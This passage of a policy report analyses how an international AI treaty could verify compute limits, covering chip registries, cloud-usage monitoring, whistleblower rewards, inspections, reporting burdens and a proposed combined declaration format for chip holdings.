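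Avellar and Grunewald suggest a trigger based on how many restricted chips a customer buys within 12 months. Sellers might avoid scrutiny by not reporting customers who cross it, so an automated system would compare their reports with export licences, invoices and shipping records, and flag missing reports. A 12-month limit would not stop a buyer from slowly building up a large stock, since someone who added 16 H100s a year could have 80 after five years. For a treaty, the agency should keep a running total of each buyer's chips and subtract those that the buyer sells or scraps.

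Resales are the weak point in preventing splitting, because manufacturers sell partly through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing every chip's paper trail through this network is not currently feasible, because it would involve many jurisdictions and company records that foreign firms don't have to disclose.

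A chip registry with no minimum holding would solve more of the problem, because splitting a holding would not reduce the number of entries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres for a related reason. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Good records would make the chips harder to obtain.

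Inspectors would still have to check the entries, and visiting thousands of small owners would be slow, so Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests instead. The authorities would pick serial numbers from a registry, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby embassy, consulate or US commercial office. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, 298 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. By Avellar and Grunewald's figures, owners already replace about 450 of every 100,000 data-centre chips each year because of faults.

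The owner would lose the use of the chip while it was away, which could stop a whole server, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending a replacement. Staff would also have to recognise fakes and swapped serial numbers. The 48-hour deadline is meant to show that a chip is still in the right country, but it would be weak evidence of the chip's address, because an owner could usually fetch it from anywhere in the country in that time.

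### Customers who divide jobs among cloud accounts

A customer who rents chips owns none, so ownership totals and sales records would not show how much computing power it uses. It could also have accounts with several cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each. Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect this, on five assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs
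- these companies record basic measurements of every job
- they know who their customers are
- they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator
- customers want to finish training within about 18 months

Cloud companies already have most of the measurements. Customers have to say what hardware they need and for how long, and the companies monitor network traffic, data entering and leaving, and energy use to keep their equipment running. Some also record how busy each chip is. They do not collect customers' code or data, which would breach customers' privacy. Information sharing is the least developed part, and Seferis and Fist describe the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

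Seferis and Fist's method starts by comparing each job with limits on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two is "potentially training". The regulator then adds up the operations of each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another or exchanged large amounts of data. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening individual jobs at 10^24. If a customer ran six successive jobs of 2 × 10^25 operations, each would be below the legal threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would prompt an inspection.

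Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through possible cases and did not test it on cloud companies' records. They acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a job needed to exchange almost no data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects detection to be difficult unless cloud companies share information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises a more basic objection: if customers can disguise training so that their own cloud company misclassifies it, any total based on those classifications will be wrong. Seferis and Fist reply that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations it needs, so the job would still exceed the limits. This is a good answer for very large jobs, where the regulator can investigate every false alarm.

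This answer is much weaker at MIRI's scale. If the legal threshold were 10^24 operations, the same screening ratio would flag jobs of 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week. Thousands of ordinary customers might run jobs of that size, and dozens of small cloud companies could host them, so the first assumption would fail too.

The time limit also suits a treaty poorly. Seferis and Fist want to make any secret training run take three years or more, by which time other developers would have overtaken it. Under an agreement that halted progress, nobody would overtake it, and the finished model could still be dangerous.

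In the meantime, regulators could use a simpler total, the number of GPU-hours each customer uses in a quarter. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extra checks on customers who exceed a set number. Sixteen H100s running continuously for 91 days would use about 35,000 GPU-hours. But as with sales notices, customers could stay under the threshold by splitting their use among several cloud companies, unless those companies combined their figures for each customer.

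### Whistleblowers and short-notice inspections

Splitting a holding usually increases the number of people who know about it, since every site needs someone to install and repair the machines. MIRI argues that an organiser with a very large number of sites could not guarantee that every technician would stay silent. Its draft provides protected reporting channels and incentives for whistleblowers, but sets no reward.

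A reward could be a share of the penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If a court fined the owner of 500 undeclared H100s the price of the chips, about $15.6 million, a technician who reported them would receive $1.6 million to $4.7 million at those rates. Rewards that large would probably also attract false reports, so inspectors would need an inexpensive way to check each claim.

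Short-notice inspections could provide that check, and the sites could be chosen at random. Suppose a country had 5,000 small holdings and 250 of them secretly belonged to one network. If inspectors visited 50 at random, they would have about a 92% chance of visiting at least one of the 250. But a visit to a lawful-looking pair of servers might reveal nothing. If inspectors recognised the connection on only one in five visits to the network's holdings, their chance of finding the network would fall to about 39%. They would therefore need the right to examine contracts, payments and network records as well as count chips.

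In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), and its proactive decisions require consensus. If that applied to inspections, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. With two members on the council, even that rule would need adjusting, for instance by excluding the inspected state from the vote.

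### Private owners and governments

Most of these remedies depend on a government that wants to enforce them. They would be much weaker if the government itself had split up its own chip holdings, because it controls the police, the company register and often the cloud companies. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has tried these remedies under a treaty.

| Remedy | Against a private owner | Against a government hiding its own chips |
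|---|---|---|
| Ban on deliberate splitting | Useful, if prosecutors can prove the purpose | Weak, because the government would police itself |
| Adding up by owner | Good, except for concealed ownership | Weak |
| Counting sets that work together | Useful once there is evidence of a connection | Useful only with outside evidence |
| Memory limit | Good, because it raises the cost | Moderate, because it adds sites to hide |
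| Sales notices | Good for new chips | Moderate, for chips bought abroad |
| Chip registry | Good for new chips | Good if foreign inspectors can check factory records |
| Monitoring cloud customers | Good for very large jobs | Weak |
| Whistleblower rewards | Good | Moderate, if informants can leave safely |
| Short-notice inspections | Good | Good, if the state cannot refuse them |

To stop a government from splitting its holdings, the drafters need evidence that it does not control. Foreign manufacturers' shipping records are the most promising, because inspectors could use them to enforce a national limit on small holdings, like the limit on exemptions in nuclear safeguards. If the records showed that a state had received 500,000 accelerators and it had declared clusters containing 440,000, 60,000 would be left over. Under a limit of 20,000, the state would have to account for the other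 40,000, however finely it had divided them. Scher and colleagues propose a complementary rule that would let the treaty's technical body require a state to consolidate its chips if it kept them in too many places to monitor.

Shipping records would cover less of the stock in a country that makes its own accelerators. China's domestic production would not appear in NVIDIA's records, so inspectors would have to count those chips as they left Chinese factories. Otherwise, the limit on small holdings would restrict states that import their chips much more than it would restrict China.

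## Reporting burden, and a declaration that combines units

Several remedies for splitting require records of small holdings, which someone would have to compile and update. The work depends on the unit of declaration and on how many owners have to report.

### A country with a million chips

Suppose a country has a million H100s in eight-chip servers at 2,123 sites. Each site has a different owner, and all the chips at a site form one cluster.

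| Number of sites | H100s at each | Total H100s | Share of the country's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 12,000 | 240,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.8% |

The next table shows how long the country's declaration would be under each unit. Speeds are in FP16, though FP8 would give the same results.

| Unit | Entries | Chips covered | Chips left out |
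|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Server | 125,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 1,123 | 99.2% | 8,000 |
| Cluster above 10^18 operations a second | 123 | 96% | 40,000 |
| Cluster above 10^19 | 23 | 84% | 160,000 |
| Cluster above 10^20 | 3 | 60% | 400,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^20 to 10^19 adds only 20 entries but 240,000 chips. Each of those 20 sites could perform 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit for a training run, in about a day. Lowering the threshold from 10^18 to 16 H100-equivalents adds 1,000 entries but only 32,000 chips.

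These percentages assume owners leave their chips where they are. If each owner of 32 chips split them into two unconnected sets of 16, the list of clusters above 16 would shrink from 1,123 entries to 123, and its coverage would fall from 99.2% to 96%.

A list of a million chips would be fairly easy to compile and store. At 200 characters per entry, the file would be 200 megabytes. The three largest owners would supply 600,000 of the entries and could export most of the information from their server management software. The 1,000 owners of single servers would supply only 8,000 entries in total, but each would have to find out that the rule existed and what it required.

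### What the US government expected reporting to cost

The US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal covered clusters above 10^20 operations a second and training runs above 10^26 operations. In the Federal Register, the department estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, reporting would take each an average of about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time.

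A declaration of hardware alone would probably take less time, because the estimate also covers reports on AI models. Every quarter, a company would have emailed the department a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions on topics such as cybersecurity and safety test results. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven further quarters.

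The department expected no significant effect on small businesses because all the companies above its thresholds were large technology firms. That would not be true of a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. If each owner of 32 chips in the invented country spent ten hours a year on reports, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, twice the department's estimate, to declare 3.2% of the country's chips.

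Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised other objections in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warning that computing thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Her first objection does not apply to a hardware declaration, which does not measure a model's capability. The second could apply if the threshold were low enough to include universities and volunteer groups that own a few servers.

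The 5,000 hours also don't include the work of officials who would read the reports. In 2024, Convergence Analysis described the Bureau of Industry and Security as severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce a chip registry without more money.

### The EU's reporting duty for data centres

The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures on energy, water, floor area and computing capacity by 15 May each year, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The scheme has an environmental purpose and does not require a list of chips, but it offers evidence of how well owners comply with this kind of reporting duty.

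Fifty of NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 servers, with 400 chips in total, would exceed 500 kilowatts. So would 35 B200 servers, which have the computing capacity of about 637 H100s. A threshold based on power therefore leaves more computing capacity undeclared as chips become more efficient. In the invented country, a 500-kilowatt threshold would cover the same 123 sites as a threshold of 10^18 operations a second.

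Few data centres reported in the first round, in 2024. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study led by the consultancy EY that the European Commission published in July 2025, estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres. Only 770 of them, or 35%, had reported. Germany had the highest reporting rate among the larger countries, at 73%, while Sweden's was 7% and six member states had no usable data. The true compliance rate may be higher, because the estimate probably includes many sites below 500 kilowatts that did not have to report.

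Governments were responsible for part of the gap. Uptime Institute's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025) found that 21 countries had not passed the necessary national rules by 31 January 2025, more than a year after the EU adopted the law. Three had not appointed anyone to run the process, so operators there could not report. MIRI's 120-day deadline would leave governments little time to pass national laws before the first declaration, though they might act faster in an emergency.

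Operators of colocation data centres, which made up 54% of the sites that reported, often cannot see how their customers' servers perform. Contracts may also forbid them from passing on customers' information.

The data were also uneven in quality. EY and its partner checked whether each data centre's figures were plausible, and considered 76.8% of the respondents reliable. Some sites appeared to have run at full load for more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. Such checks find impossible figures, but they would probably have missed an operator who declared 300 servers instead of 400. According to the study, the measure of server capacity may also have been too vague to describe servers with GPUs. A treaty that used TPP would avoid that problem.

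Reporting problems continued in the second round. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), confidentiality concerns compromised the round, and the data the Netherlands published showed persistent errors.

### Keeping the entries current

A list of chips goes out of date whenever a technician replaces a chip. Published failure rates differ by a factor of more than 60, largely because they measure different things.

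Several of them count interruptions to training. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an H100 at about one every 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year. This is almost exactly the rate for all 419 of Meta's interruptions, so it probably includes faults in networks and other equipment.

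A later training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 3.3 GPU or memory interruptions a year for every 100 chips.

Many interruptions do not require a new chip. *Leto* (2026) cites data from ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where it resolved 73%. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU faults, excluding the faults that a restart resolves would lower the rate from 9% to between 2.5% and 7%. A repair or reset would resolve some of the remaining faults.

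Records of replaced parts are closer to what a registry needs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a year of results from a cluster of 128 V100s, the GPU generation before the A100. Its operators dealt with 58 incidents but replaced only eight parts, a count that covers network cards and CPUs as well as GPUs. The highest rate comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, relies on the Titan data to assume that 30% of chips fail each year. However, Titan began operating in 2012, and the GPUs installed in 2017 lasted much longer than the original ones.

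| Source of the rate | What it counts | Chips a year | Changes among a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Chips replaced because of faults | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | Interruptions caused by GPUs or their memory | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| CNAS | Estimated failures under heavy use | 5% | 50,000 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | All replaced parts, including other devices | 6.25% | 62,500 |
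| Data Center Dynamics | Interruptions caused by GPUs or their memory | 9% | 91,000 |
| Epoch AI | Probably interruptions of every kind | 17.5% | 175,000 |
| *GATE* | Failures of much older GPUs | 30% | 300,000 |

At a 5% annual failure rate, owners in the invented country would replace 50,000 chips a year, or about 137 a day. Each of the three largest sites would replace about 27 a day, while the owner of a single server would replace one every two and a half years. Sending a separate notice for each chip would be wasteful. If every owner sent one file per quarter, the government would receive 8,492 files a year, whatever the failure rate.

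Replacing a chip with another of the same model does not change the computing power of a server or cluster. An entry that gave only the number and type of chips would therefore stay correct after the replacement, but inspectors could no longer match serial numbers against it.

Some broken chips also leave the site. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5%, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The declaration should let owners mark a chip as away for repair, with the date and destination, so inspectors do not count it as missing.

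Ordinary purchases would cause more changes than failures would. If owners replaced their equipment every five years, 200,000 chips would leave service each year and another 200,000 would arrive. Those 400,000 changes are eight times the number caused by a 5% failure rate. Manufacturers could reduce the work by including a file of serial numbers with each delivery for the buyer to add to its declaration.

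### How often to report

Total reporting time depends heavily on how often small owners have to report. Suppose, as a guess, that each of the 123 largest sites needs 40 hours a year, each owner of 32 chips needs two hours a quarter, and each owner of a single server needs half an hour a year. The total would be 13,420 hours a year, or seven to eight full-time jobs, and the owners of 32 chips would spend 60% of those hours.

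If those owners reported once a year instead, they would save 6,000 hours. But under MIRI's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 32 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about a year, so an owner could complete a prohibited training run between two reports. Reporting every six months would still save 4,000 hours and leave less time for such a run.

More frequent reports would not help with the largest sites, because 200,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 84 minutes. Inspectors would have to monitor those sites continuously. They would use the declaration to identify which chips to monitor and to check whether any had left.

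### Who should file

Because the Commerce Department's proposal covered both developing and possessing a cluster, a cluster's builder and its owner might both have had to report it. The proposal also covered the foreign branches of US companies. If a treaty took this approach, the United States and Malaysia would both declare an American company's data centre in Malaysia. Assigning every chip to the state where it is located would avoid the double count.

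No single party has all the information that a declaration needs.

| Possible filer | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Model, serial number, shipping date, first buyer | Later owners and the chip's present location |
| Owner | Purchases, sales, repairs and contents of its servers | Other customers' equipment in a shared building |
| Data centre operator | Address, power supply, tenants and often the building's network | Contents of tenants' servers |
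| State | Totals from all the reports it receives | Anything that the others leave out |

The owner is the best party to list the chips, because it pays for them and arranges their repair. The operator of a shared building should report the address, the tenants and any network connections between them. The operator can also help check the owners' declarations. If a tenant declared one eight-chip server but regularly used 200 kilowatts, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

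A government could test its forms and software on the first declarations from the largest owners. NVIDIA's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The state would combine the reports and send them to the other parties. It would also be responsible under the treaty for any errors, including those of private owners, so it would have a reason to check their reports first.

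### Secrecy and the risk of attack

Under the EU's scheme, the Commission and member states "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres", a clause quoted in the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope pushed for the clause. According to Euronews (2026), 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for its removal.

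The Commission has since moved towards publishing some information about individual sites. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that a regulation the Commission published in September would create public labels for data centres of at least 500 kilowatts, starting by 15 August 2027. The labels would grade sites on measures such as energy efficiency and water use.

A treaty could keep more information secret, because only inspectors need the details. The Commerce Department's proposal would have protected companies' answers under a law that bans disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The department described the information as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but it planned to receive the quarterly notices by email.

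Governments could still publish national totals, and researchers could compare these with their own estimates and point out large differences. The public version of a site's declaration could give its capacity as a broad range. Estonia reported ranges for three data centres to the EU, and the EY study left them out because it needed exact numbers to calculate averages. But a range would be enough to show that a site was above a treaty's threshold.

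An enemy could also use the declaration to choose targets for an attack. The 23 largest sites in the invented country hold 84% of its chips. Each would draw more than 10 megawatts, so satellites could probably find them anyway, and declaring their addresses would reveal little. But the 100 sites with 1,200 chips would draw only about 1.5 megawatts each, and a foreign government might not know about them.

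The smallest sites are poor military targets, but they would attract thieves. A set of 32 H100s is worth about $1 million, at about $31,000 per chip, and might be in a university building with ordinary locks. The state could give the other parties only cryptographic hashes of these owners' entries. Hackers would still value the state's own database of addresses, so the state should keep it off the internet.

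Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, which is one reason they limit it to projects with thousands of chips. In the invented country, that limit would suggest closely monitoring at most 123 sites. The state would still need some record of the other 40,000 chips.

### A combined declaration

A treaty could use each unit where it works best. The cluster would determine who has to submit a full declaration, and the declaration would list individual chips. It would have four parts:

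1. Each owner of a cluster above the threshold declares its location, network, total TPP and total memory.
2. The owner attaches a list of the cluster's chips, including spares, with their serial numbers and the server that contains each one.
3. Manufacturers report how many chips of each model they shipped, with the serial numbers and buyers.
4. Owners below the threshold report their address and the number of chips of each model once a year.

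The table shows an invented entry for one of the sites with 1,200 chips. The owner has replaced 15 chips since the previous quarter, which matches a failure rate of 5% a year.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cluster number and date | 0047, 31 March 2028 |
| Site | Hall 2, 14 Canal Road, with map coordinates |
| Owner, operator and filer | Northern Compute Ltd, Canal Data Centres Ltd, filed by the owner |
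| Accelerators | 1,200 H100s, eight-chip board version |
| Arrangement | 147 servers with eight chips each, and 24 spare chips |
| Total TPP | 18,988,800 (1,200 H100-equivalents) |
| Total accelerator memory | 96,000 GB |
| Network inside the site | One 400 Gbit/s port per chip |
| Links to other declared sites | None |
| Changes since the last report | 15 chips replaced; 12 sent to the manufacturer, 3 kept for inspection |
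| Attached list | 1,200 serial numbers, each with model, server, cabinet and status |

The total includes the spare chips because the owner could install them within hours. The 15 broken chips are not in the total, but the owner would list their serial numbers separately until the manufacturer or an inspector confirmed what had happened to them.

The chip list would also make the cluster boundary less important. If the owner of 32 chips divided them between two buildings, the cluster would disappear from the next declaration, but its last report would have to give the chips' serial numbers and new addresses. Two holdings of 16 would appear among the yearly reports from small owners, and the government could ask the owner whether the two sets still worked together.

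The government could use manufacturers' reports to check whether small owners were responding. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the country's clusters would account for 992,000 chips, so the small owners' yearly reports should add up to the remaining 8,000. If only 35% of the small owners replied, as in the EU's first round, about 5,200 chips would be missing. Most would probably be in offices and laboratories, but if someone had gathered all the missing chips in one place, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 54 hours. The government could find out who had not replied from the manufacturers' lists of buyers, although resold chips would take longer to trace.

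The combined declaration takes more work than a plain list of clusters, mainly because of the attached lists and the 1,000 yearly reports. On the earlier assumptions, the small owners' reports would take only 500 hours a year. The time large owners would need depends on how much their software could fill in.

MIRI's draft treaty is the closest existing proposal because its register covers both clusters and their chips, but it does not require owners below the threshold to report yearly. The Global Compute Pause Button and Baker's 2023 scheme start from chip registries instead.

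The US government's former Data Center Validated End-User programme combined units on a smaller scale: it approved whole data centres and had them keep inventories of their hardware.
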